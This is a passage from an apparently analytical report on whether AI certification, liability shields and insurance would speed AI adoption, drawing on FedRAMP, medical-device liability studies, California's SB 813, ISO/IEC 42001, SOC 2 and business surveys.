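The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages launches also prevents some successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would reduce total app use by about 31% in the long run. The success of AI products is probably just as hard to predict, so requiring a certificate for every new product before launch could have a similar effect.

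There are reasons not to apply these numbers directly to certification. The GDPR restricts what firms may do with personal data, so it reduced their revenue as well as raising their costs. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A certificate by itself doesn't remove a source of income. The law also applied to any app with European users, wherever its developer was based, so Janßen and colleagues had no clearly unaffected group for comparison.

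The most important difference is that the GDPR gave compliant firms no widely recognised mark to show customers. A website worried about fines could not easily tell whether a small supplier followed the rules, so a well-known name may have looked safer. A trusted certificate might have helped small suppliers keep those customers. So although the websites' behaviour is evidence that compliance burdens favour large firms, it may also be an argument for certification.

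### One certificate in place of many reviews

Supporters argue that certification can reduce the total amount of checking. Without a common certificate, an AI supplier may face a separate security review from every large customer. Suppose each review costs the supplier €5,000 and a certificate costs €50,000. If every customer accepts the certificate instead of a review, the supplier saves money from its eleventh customer onwards. If each customer still does half of its own review, the supplier needs more than 20 customers to save money. An established supplier with many customers would recover the cost of the certificate in either case, but a new one with three customers would not.

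The saving also depends on customers agreeing on which certificate to accept, because a new certificate that only some of them recognise would add to the supplier's work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and that firms are unsure which to follow or whom to hire to check them. Faveri and colleagues expect consistent rules across countries to make entry easier for new firms, which is reasonable, but they don't measure the effect.

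The US government applies shared assessment to cloud computing through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A cloud service generally needs FedRAMP authorisation before federal agencies can use it for government data. Under the programme's traditional route, an independent assessor tests the service against a common list of security controls, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence, though each still makes its own decision.

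One assessment can give a supplier access to the whole federal government, a market that stays largely closed to suppliers that have not passed, however good their products are. The traditional route also required an agency to sponsor the application, so a newcomer had to find a willing government customer before it could qualify. A large firm with existing federal contracts could do this far more easily.

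Agencies have not automatically reused one another's FedRAMP assessments either. In 2022 Congress passed a law telling them to presume an existing assessment adequate, which it would have had little reason to do if they had always relied on one another's work. FedRAMP's traditional route also required approval for significant changes to an authorised service, so agencies could end up with older software than private customers had.

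An AI product offered to federal agencies as a cloud service also needs FedRAMP authorization. FedRAMP covers security, so the shared assessment replaces only part of an agency's review. For example, an agency still has to test separately whether a system gives accurate answers about pensions.

FedRAMP also shows why evidence for the saving is hard to find. A supplier's federal sales will almost certainly rise after authorisation, because the rule blocked most of them before. To show that a shared certificate speeds adoption, researchers would need to know how long agencies took to approve similar services when each did its own review, and how many suppliers never applied.

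## Liability protection and insurance

The risk of a lawsuit can keep a useful AI system off the market, or stop a cautious buyer from using it. A certificate may reduce that risk if the law protects its holder in court, or if an insurer will cover certified systems. But when a system does harm, the protection may only change who bears the loss.

### How a certificate can protect a defendant

In an ordinary American negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The weakest form of liability protection lets the defendant offer its certificate as evidence of care, which the judge or jury can weigh against the other evidence.

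A rebuttable presumption is stronger. The court assumes that a certified defendant took reasonable care unless the claimant produces evidence that it didn't. Claimants usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption may change little when the evidence is easy to find, but it matters more when the evidence is in a developer's internal records.

A certificate that serves as a full defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves negligence. Federal law can also displace state claims (preemption). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that medical devices approved through the FDA's most demanding route were exempt from state liability claims about features the agency had reviewed.

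### Supply, care and demand

Suppose an AI system costs 50 to supply. Meeting a certifier's safety standard costs another 20 and leaves an expected harm of 40 per system. Extra monitoring, which the standard doesn't require, costs a further 15 and cuts the expected harm to 10.

If the supplier has to pay for all the harm, monitoring is worthwhile because it lowers the supplier's total cost from 110 to 95. If the certificate is a full defence, the supplier pays nothing for harm, so its cost is 70 without monitoring and 85 with it. It therefore meets the standard but doesn't monitor. The lower cost lets it sell more systems, but each one does four times as much harm as it would with monitoring.

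| Value of the system to its buyer | Who suffers the harm | Supplier pays for harm | Certificate is a full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Outsiders | Not sold | Sold, with a net loss of 20 |
| 100 | Outsiders | Sold, with a net gain of 5 | Sold, with a net loss of 10 |
| 100 | The buyer | Sold, with a net gain of 5 | Not sold |
| 120, where lawsuits cost the supplier an extra 30 | Outsiders | Not sold | Sold, with a net gain of 10 |

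The third row shows how a liability shield can reduce adoption. A buyer who expects 40 of uncompensated harm will pay only 60 for a system worth 100, which doesn't cover the supplier's cost of 70. Monitoring would raise the system's value to the buyer to 90 and the supplier's cost to 85, so a sale would be possible if buyers could see the monitoring. They often can't, and the supplier's promise to do more than the standard requires is hard to check.

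The last row provides the strongest argument for a liability shield. If legal fees and mistaken awards add 30 to the supplier's cost, liability prevents the sale of a system that would have done more good than harm. The argument for protection therefore depends on how much lawsuits cost beyond the harm they compensate.

The effect of liability protection on adoption also depends on whom it covers. If a law protects only the developer, an injured patient may instead sue the hospital that used the system. The developer would then be more eager to sell, but the hospital would be more reluctant to buy.

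### What happened when liability rules changed

Liability has changed abruptly in several industries, and researchers have compared the affected firms or products with similar unaffected ones. These studies measured patents, product launches and accidents, but not the adoption of AI.

The clearest case of liability holding back new products began with jaw implants. Vitek, the leading American maker, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market, which brought them little revenue.

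Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patenting of implants fell by 36% after 1990 relative to other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the fall was in products that had not caused the lawsuits. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Galasso and Luo estimated the potential cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided.

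In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative, and the delay was long enough that other causes could have contributed.

Start-ups that build AI products on a large developer's model could face the same problem. A developer that got 1% of its revenue but half its lawsuits from medical uses might forbid them. But DuPont sold an ordinary industrial material and left testing to the implant makers. An AI developer designs the part of the product where mistakes are most likely and can often correct them, so shielding it from liability would remove a more useful incentive than shielding a supplier like DuPont. The 1998 exemption also depended on the supplier's role and required no certificate.

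*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study of lawsuits against device makers themselves, followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. A firm facing a mass lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years, was 40% less likely during that time to submit a new product for approval in the same category. Its rivals also submitted fewer products in that category, with a drop about half as large. Launches recovered within about two years of the lawsuit's end, and patenting never fell.

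One reason for the delay may be that claimants can present a redesign as proof that the original was defective. An AI developer facing a lawsuit might hold back a safety update for the same reason, at least where the court would admit the update as evidence.

Devices launched during and after these lawsuits seem to have been safer. They drew fewer reports of problems, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of those reports. But Galasso and Luo couldn't measure how often doctors used each device, so lower use may partly explain why there were fewer reports.

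They also found that after the *Riegel* ruling, lawsuits against devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review fell relative to lawsuits against other high-risk devices. Among the protected devices, lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer launches. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to low-risk ones after the ruling, which suggests that manufacturers responded to the protection.

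Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they used medical devices, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring adoption, and it suggests that protecting a supplier from liability can also affect its customers. A hospital's lawyers would want to know who could still be held liable before they approved an AI system whose developer was protected.

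*Riegel* gives only limited support for shielding certified AI systems from liability, because few AI certificates are likely to involve as much scrutiny as the review that the protected devices had passed. The fall in injuries after the FDA relaxed its rules is also evidence against a shield. Rogers attributes that fall partly to device makers losing a legal defence.

Horvath argues in *Medical Device Dangers* that lawsuits also push manufacturers to investigate and disclose risks that doctors and patients need to know about. This works only if someone notices the harm. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of device problems in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that published reports predicted lawsuits but the unpublished ones did not. An applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects may never learn of the error, so the employer and the supplier face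 little risk of a lawsuit from her even without liability protection.

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits, some of them over planes decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 exempted manufacturers from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna later resumed production of small piston-engined planes. The law may well have increased supply, though the economy was also growing.

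In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year limit on manufacturers' liability to study safety. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. The manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the fall probably came from owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer.

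This is good evidence that a shield can make users more careful, but the result probably depends on two features of old aircraft. First, pilots risk their own lives and can do a lot to prevent a crash, whereas a pedestrian can't make a self-driving car safer. Second, the manufacturer has little control over an old aircraft, but an AI developer often keeps control of its system through updates, so a shield that lasts as long as the certificate could also make the developer less careful.

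### California's SB 813

California came close to making AI certification a liability shield. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced Senate Bill 813 in February 2025, and its sponsor was Fathom, which campaigns for private bodies to verify AI. Early versions would have let the state's Attorney General approve private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. The table shows how the bill's liability protection shrank.

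| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm | Whom it helped |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification was a full defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Any defendant, including firms that used the system |
| May 2025 | Certification created a rebuttable presumption of due care | The developer only |
| January 2026 | No presumption | Nobody |
| July 2026 and as enacted | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Either side |

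The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. Under the bill's March text, if one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The analysis warned that firms would avoid looking for dangers in a certified system, because their findings might later show that they had caused harm intentionally. This would be worse than firms doing only what the standard requires, because the certifier would also lose reports of failures.

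The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the defence was unnecessary because a company that met a meaningful standard could already tell a court so. They also argued that if the standard was inadequate, the defence would unjustly deny victims valid claims. These are strong arguments against a full defence, but the group gave less weight to a developer's wish to know what liability it might face before it launches a product.

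The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, also opposed the bill, although its members stood to gain from the near-total liability protection. It objected that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise, and that the bill shut industry out of the certifying bodies. Its opposition suggests that companies may value protection less than certainty about what they must do to get it.

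Fathom told senators that the bill combined "legal risk mitigation, regulatory innovation, and business incentive alignment", according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the original version expected trust and legal clarity to bring widespread adoption. Neither offered a measurement. Fathom also had an interest in the bill, since the Judiciary Committee's analysis described it as hoping to become one of the certifiers.

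The committee's amendments replaced the full defence with the presumption of due care. A claimant could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it would probably have made little difference to a claimant who had such evidence. It protected only developers, which gave a hospital or bank no direct legal reason to choose a certified system.

The bill then stalled in committee in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). When it returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. TechNet, a technology trade association, now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. The complaint had some merit, since a developer would have had to pay for an assessment with no defined legal benefit.

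Amendments in July 2026 added the clause on audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). By then the Chamber had offered to drop its opposition if legislators changed the bill. Its remaining concerns included whether the new standards would be advisory or would become regulation in practice. This is also a question about liability, because courts may treat a recognised standard as a measure of reasonable care.

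The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither a full defence nor a presumption. Audits remain voluntary, and failing to follow a standard identified under the law does not by itself make a firm liable.

The final clause applies to any audit performed to a recognised standard, whatever the auditor found. A developer can use a favourable audit to show that it took care, and a claimant can presumably use a critical one to show that the developer knew of a problem. Companies that already know of problems therefore have a reason not to commission an audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving independent verification organisations, so the law can't yet have measurably affected AI use.

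### Other state and federal protections

Other American laws protect firms that follow a recognised framework and do not require a certificate. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 protects a firm that discovers its own violation through testing, or through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's AI risk framework.

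Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, presumed that developers and deployers had used reasonable care if they met its requirements. Only each state's attorney general could enforce the Colorado and Texas laws, so their protections applied to government penalties, not private injury claims. An independent certificate could help a company prove that it followed a framework, but the company's own records could also serve as evidence.

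The RISE Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems. Developers would have had to publish documentation about their models but would not have needed a certificate. Professionals would have stayed responsible for the advice they gave patients or clients. As with medical devices after *Riegel*, this protection might make developers more willing to supply such tools and professionals more hesitant to use them.

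The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would require large developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed IVO twice a year, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A new federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. An assessment would therefore increase the legal exposure of a developer that falls short.

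The SAFETY Act of 2002 already combines official approval with limited liability for sellers of anti-terrorism technology. Sellers can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for approval. Those approved must carry an agreed amount of insurance, and their liability for a terrorist attack can't exceed that amount. Victims are therefore more likely to receive some compensation than if sellers had a full defence and no insurance, but they still bear any losses above the limit.

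### Insurance as a reason to certify

Insurance can increase adoption by replacing an unpredictable loss with a known yearly cost. It could also make certification more useful, because an insurer may be able to interpret a technical assessment that the buyer can't. The buyer then needs to understand only the premium and what the policy covers.

It is becoming less certain that companies' existing insurance policies cover harm from AI, as many companies have assumed. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude some claims arising from generative AI. A firm whose insurer adopts such a clause has to bear the risk itself, buy separate cover or avoid the excluded use. This could slow adoption, but it could also create demand for certificates if insurers accept them as grounds for restoring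 cover.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has built its business on linking certification to insurance. Its AIUC-1 standard covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Suppliers of agents can seek certification to the standard, and the company also arranges insurance linked to it. The insurance gives customers a promise of payment in addition to the certificate, but only for losses the policy covers.

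Suppose a hospital has a 1% chance each year of losing 2 million because of an uncertified AI system, and a 0.5% chance with a certified one. The expected annual losses are 20,000 and 10,000. If the insurer adds 30% for its expenses and profit, the premiums are 26,000 and 13,000. A certificate that costs the supplier 50,000 a year would save more than it costs once four hospitals used the system. The supplier could recover this cost by charging each hospital slightly more.

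The insurer would first need to know that certified systems are half as risky. With 1,000 policies of each kind, it would expect about ten claims a year from uncertified systems and five from certified ones, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 of each, it would expect about 100 and 50, which would be much stronger evidence. Until insurers have that much claims data, a discount shows only that an underwriter believes in the standard or that the insurer wants new customers.

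An insurer has more reason than most to care whether unsafe systems pass certification, because it pays when a certified system fails. But a company that arranges policies on behalf of insurers may earn a commission on each sale without paying claims. It then has less reason to want a strict standard, unless those insurers check the standard themselves.

An insurer whose policy covers up to 50 million has little reason to distinguish between a loss of 50 million and one of 50 billion, so it will favour standards that prevent common, moderately expensive claims, such as data leaks or wrong advice to customers. Such standards could help ordinary businesses adopt AI agents while doing almost nothing about the worst harms.

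Liability shields and insurance can also conflict. Firms buy liability insurance because someone may sue them. If a certificate protected them from every claim, they would need less cover, and insurers would have less reason to examine the certified system. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want insurance prices to reflect certification, so they need the law to leave some liability in place.

### Can insurers price rare, very large losses?

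Insurers normally set prices from past claims, which are very little help in pricing disasters that have never happened. Suppose an AI failure would cost 10 billion. The expected annual loss is 10 million if the failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, but only 100,000 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Twenty years without a disaster would be 98% likely in the first case and more than 99.9% likely in the second, so that record would barely help an insurer choose between the two prices.

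AI also makes it more likely that many claims will arrive together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of losing 1 million. If they use unrelated systems, their insurer would pay about 10 million a year on average, and more than 20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they all rely on one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs far more capital and has to charge for it.

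Certification doesn't remove the risk that one faulty model causes losses at many hospitals at once, and it could increase that risk by leading more hospitals to choose the same approved model. Each hospital may be safer, but their combined losses could become harder to insure. An insurer could respond by limiting how many customers of one model it covers, which would leave some willing buyers without a policy.

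Insurance premiums also can't make a developer face the full cost of harm that exceeds its wealth, even if the insurer knows the exact probability of that harm. A company worth 50 billion that causes 500 billion of harm can lose only 50 billion, so it has no financial reason to insure against the other 450 billion.

Governments have sometimes intervened when private insurers wouldn't cover a disaster alone. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many insurers excluded terrorism from their commercial policies. In 2002 Congress required them to offer the cover again and agreed to share large losses. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site and contribute to a common pool if an accident costs more. The two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for anything beyond that.

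A government promise to cover the largest losses could make advanced AI nominally insurable and reassure firms that want to use it. But it would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent those losses. If the government required a certificate for this coverage and a certifier wrongly certified an unsafe system, taxpayers could be left with a loss that no private insurer had been willing to accept.

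## AI adoption with and without certification today

More than a billion people use AI, and most of that use grew without safety certification. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first certifiable standard for managing AI, in December 2023, when ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users. Accredited certification to the standard began only in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications. Distrust hasn't closed the market in the way Akerlof described, though certification might still have increased use, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

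Business use has also grown quickly. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, reports that the share of UK businesses with ten or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. In the EU the share rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

Most of this use is shallow. Only 10% of UK businesses that use AI say they use it extensively. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) summarises a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms, which found that around 70% used AI to some degree but only 7% described their use as significant. Certificates might therefore matter more for deeper use than for a first trial.

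Estimates of the level of adoption vary widely between the surveys. The ONS mentions a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms reported using AI, about twice the ONS's own figure. It explains that such surveys define use more broadly. The growth rates within each survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys.

### Where distrust still holds firms back

*AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked which obstacles had kept each business from adopting AI, then how significant each one was. DSIT reports that businesses considered ethical concerns the most significant obstacle, but only the businesses that named an obstacle rated it. Multiplying the share of businesses that named each obstacle by its significance rating gives a different order.

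| Obstacle | Businesses that named it | Of those, share that called it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

A safety certificate can't give a business a use for AI or teach its staff to use it. It might ease some of the ethical concerns, but people in follow-up interviews often worried about job losses and the loss of human contact, which have little to do with whether a system is safe.

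In those interviews, the most common worries about deploying AI safely were data security and accurate output, which a certifier could examine. But most businesses said that concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. Businesses that didn't use AI were more distrustful, often because they didn't understand how it would work for them. Some wanted clearer industry standards, or examples of AI that others had tested. An independent test showing that a tool saves time in a similar firm might persuade them, but a certificate for the supplier's risk management probably wouldn't.

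The time certification could save is also limited. Among UK businesses that had adopted AI, 71% had considered it for about a year before deploying it, and only 16% for longer.

The EU figures suggest that certification could affect adoption more. Eurostat asked firms why they had considered AI but not used it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, a summary by the Bulgarian business group AI Council at BCCI, reports that 70.31% cited a lack of expertise, 53.61% were unsure of the legal consequences, and only 17.79% said AI wasn't useful. Because these firms had considered AI, their answers are better evidence about marginal buyers than answers from a sample in which most firms see no use for it. In the UK survey, too, 43% of businesses planning to adopt AI cited unclear regulation, compared with 28% of all businesses. Still, a certificate settles a legal question only if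 courts or regulators accept it.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In the UK, 49% of businesses with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. In the EU, the gap grew from 24 to 38 percentage points in two years, according to AI World. Small firms may trust AI less. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*, based on a survey of 1,320 micro and small UK firms, lists trust as an obstacle alongside cost and skills. But large firms also have more money and technical staff, and they have the purchasing departments that can ask for certificates. Of the UK businesses that use AI, 27% told DSIT's interviewers that they had spent nothing on it in 2024. A firm that signs up for a free chatbot has no contract negotiation in which to ask for a certificate.

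AI use in the UK ranges from 13% of construction businesses to 58% of information and communication businesses. Distrust could explain some of that difference, but so could the amount of desk work in each industry. The ONS reports that 41% of businesses faced no barriers in the previous three months. Businesses that did face barriers named cost or a lack of expertise more often than regulatory issues.

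Both UK surveys leave out many of the sectors where safety matters most. The ONS figures exclude finance and insurance, public administration, and state-run health and education. The DSIT survey includes finance but not health, education or public administration. Official figures are therefore good for builders and shops but much poorer for hospitals, schools and benefits offices, where a wrong answer may harm a patient, a pupil or a claimant. The surveys make it unlikely that distrust is the main obstacle for the average business, but it could still be the main obstacle for hospitals.

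### The certificates now on sale

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest thing to a general AI certificate. To obtain it, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its AI risks and assess the impact of any system that could seriously affect people. *LAAF* also lists controls for data, transparency and dealings with other companies. Certification is voluntary and usually lasts three years, with annual checks, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

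ISO/IEC 42001 lets contracts, laws and circumstances define which risks are unacceptable. Two certified companies could therefore accept very different levels of risk, as long as each followed its own documented process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate doesn't attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, the kind that gives suppliers a recognised way to show compliance with EU law.

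The *ISO Survey 2025* from Global ACI, the association of accreditation bodies, is the first edition of the main international survey to count certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It reports more than 3.28 million certificates for all the management standards it covers, 2.95 million of them for the three largest. The other 13 standards had about 271,000 a year earlier, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). If those grew by about 10%, as the three largest did, that leaves roughly 30,000 to 40,000 for ISO/IEC 42001 and a newly counted compliance management standard combined. This is a crude estimate, and the number for AI could be far smaller. By comparison, ISO 9001, the general quality standard, has 1.6 million.

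Companies of different sizes and kinds hold certificates. Amazon Web Services obtained one in November 2024 for four AI services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and AWS reports that it passed its first yearly check without findings. KPMG Canada (2026), a consultancy, says that certification gave it experience to share with clients. Dynascale, which sells AI and workforce software, is believed to be the first holder on the Isle of Man, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). Dynascale had more recognition to gain from a certificate than Amazon, which was already one of the largest cloud companies.

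BSI, Britain's standards body, reports that 26% of organisations say they are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for which BSI also sells certification. A firm can take such steps without hiring a certifier, so the figure measures interest in the standard more than demand for the certificate.

There is almost no evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 increases sales or use. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report better reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. Reputation and trust are not direct measures of sales or use. Amazon could provide better evidence from its billing records by checking whether use of its four certified services grew faster after November 2024 than use of its uncertified ones. That comparison would still be imperfect because a company will probably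 certify the services it most wants to sell.

SOC 2 is more established and has more influence on purchasing. The American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body, created this data-handling standard. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls and gives its opinion in an audit report, which suppliers often advertise as a certification although it technically isn't one. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Every report covers security, and suppliers can add other topics such as privacy.

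Large buyers came to insist on SOC 2 because they remain responsible for data they share with suppliers. A bank has to answer for a leak of customer data at its software supplier, so its security team wants evidence before the bank signs a contract. Once enough large customers expect a SOC 2 report, a supplier without one must fill in long questionnaires or may be dropped from the shortlist. Papakonstantinou and colleagues regard this as a success for certification. But as with FedRAMP, if a supplier sells more after meeting a purchase requirement, that doesn't show that buyers trust it more.

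Requiring certification could increase or decrease the total use of AI systems. A SOC 2 report may let a cautious security team approve an AI tool that it would otherwise have rejected, but requiring the report may also keep staff waiting for months while a start-up completes its audit. No published study appears to separate these two effects.

The Swiss Digital Trust Label is aimed at the public and covers digital services, including ones that use AI. In a survey, it raised people's stated willingness to use AI, but there seem to be no published figures on whether services gained users after receiving it.

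### Why few firms ask for independent assurance

AI suppliers' demand for certification is weak, which suggests that certificates do not reliably win customers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, studied the reasons in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (2026). It concludes that regulation, liability or market expectations drive the demand that exists. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt lists what holds demand back: unclear regulatory expectations, little awareness of what independent assurance offers, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks of new systems.

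Pratt also describes a workshop that Partnership on AI helped to run in Glasgow, where 76 respondents were asked which measures looked most promising for raising demand for assurance. Legislation was chosen by 46%, and 41% chose greater transparency, through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. People who attend a workshop on AI assurance probably want more of it, so they aren't a fair sample of buyers. But even this audience favoured legislation over waiting for customers to ask for assurance.

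Weak demand for certification is evidence against the claim that distrust is holding back many buyers. A hospital that wanted an AI system and doubted only its safety would have good reason to pay for an independent check, or make the supplier pay for one.

Buyers may not ask for certificates because no respected one exists, and certifiers may not invest in one because buyers don't ask. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) described this problem and recommended that governments, or companies with large purchasing budgets, create the first demand. Large buyers can do this, as they did with SOC 2. It is less clear whether buyers would then use more AI or the same amount with more paperwork.

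Low demand is also weak evidence of whether certification would make AI safer. An employer has limited reason to pay for proof that its hiring system treats applicants fairly, because the applicants bear most of the harm if it doesn't. According to Pratt, assurers say customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service, though many harms would first appear then.

The size of Britain's AI assurance market is weak evidence that certification is common or speeds adoption. The UK government counts more than 524 companies in the market, with an estimated 12,500 employees, but independent assurance firms are a fairly small part of it, and the total covers much more than certification. The government also says the quality of what companies in the market sell is unclear. Certificates of skill in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. Spending on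 assurance would also grow if firms used more AI for unrelated reasons and then bought tools to manage it.

### What industry surveys can't separate

Papakonstantinou and colleagues link AI governance with faster adoption by citing surveys from Bain and IBM. Such surveys can show this link even if governance has no effect on adoption.

Suppose that 100 of 200 firms are well run, and that 60% of the well-run firms and 20% of the others adopt AI quickly, whether or not they have AI governance. Suppose also that 80 of the well-run firms have AI governance, compared with 20 of the others.

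| | Well-run firms | Other firms | Quick adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 firms with AI governance | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 |
| 100 firms without it | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 |

In this example, governance has no effect on how quickly firms adopt AI, yet a survey would find that 52% of firms with governance adopt quickly, compared with 28% of those without it. The quality of management is a confounder because it affects both whether a firm has governance and how quickly it adopts AI. The problem isn't merely theoretical, since the ONS reports that British firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI.

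Causation could also run the other way, with firms reporting more governance because they have adopted more AI. A firm with 50 AI tools needs an inventory, rules and someone in charge, while a firm with one chatbot may do without them.

Bain sells advice on AI, and IBM sells both advice and software for AI governance. This gives them a reason to publish the favourable interpretation of their surveys, though it doesn't make the surveys wrong. Internal governance also differs from third-party certification, because a firm can have good rules for AI without showing them to anyone outside. Its staff may adopt AI faster because they know what they are allowed to do. Even a study that isolated the causal effect of internal governance wouldn't show whether a certificate adds anything.

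### Medical AI after clearance

Medicine provides a partial test, because the FDA has already authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. If hospitals were holding back mainly because they lacked an official judgement of safety, authorised devices should spread quickly.

Many AI medical devices with clearance don't seem to be widely used. In American insurance claims up to mid-2023, use was concentrated in a few products, mainly for heart disease and diabetic eye disease, and some cleared devices had few recorded patients. Claims data understate total use because they miss AI tools that have no billing code of their own, including much of the software that radiologists use.

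Payment is part of the reason. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI system that can detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, but American clinics had no dedicated billing code for this kind of test until 2021. Before then, they could lawfully use the system but had no simple way to charge for it. If an AI tool costs a hospital $3 per scan and saves $2 worth of a radiologist's time, the hospital loses $1 on every scan, however safe the tool is. If an insurer pays the hospital $4 per scan, that loss becomes a $3 gain.

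The tool also has to fit the way doctors work. A warning that appears in the radiologist's usual list of scans takes seconds to read, but one that requires a separate login may go unread. False alarms can use up any time the tool saves. A regulator can clear a tool without examining how it would work with each hospital's software.

Adoption also depends on evidence of benefit. Many AI devices reached the American market through the equivalence route, which seldom requires proof that patients do better. A hospital may believe that such a device is safe and still see no reason to buy it. The coronary stents that Grennan and Town studied gained users during demanding trials, which suggests that doctors respond more to good evidence about outcomes than to permission to sell.

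Clearance still matters because hospitals generally couldn't buy these products without it. Nobody can observe how much hospitals would use AI if clearance didn't exist. In other industries too, certifying an AI product may remove one obstacle to a sale while another still blocks it.

### A study that could measure the effect

The clearest test of whether certification speeds adoption would be to introduce it in stages, in random order, and record how much people use AI. Without random order, keen suppliers and capable buyers would come first, as they do in the industry surveys.

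Randomising when suppliers are assessed would mostly measure how a certificate affects its holder, because customers could move from suppliers still awaiting assessment to certified ones. If 120 suppliers apply and a certifier can assess 30 a quarter, a lottery could decide who goes first. Researchers would then compare all the suppliers assessed early, including those that failed, with those still waiting.

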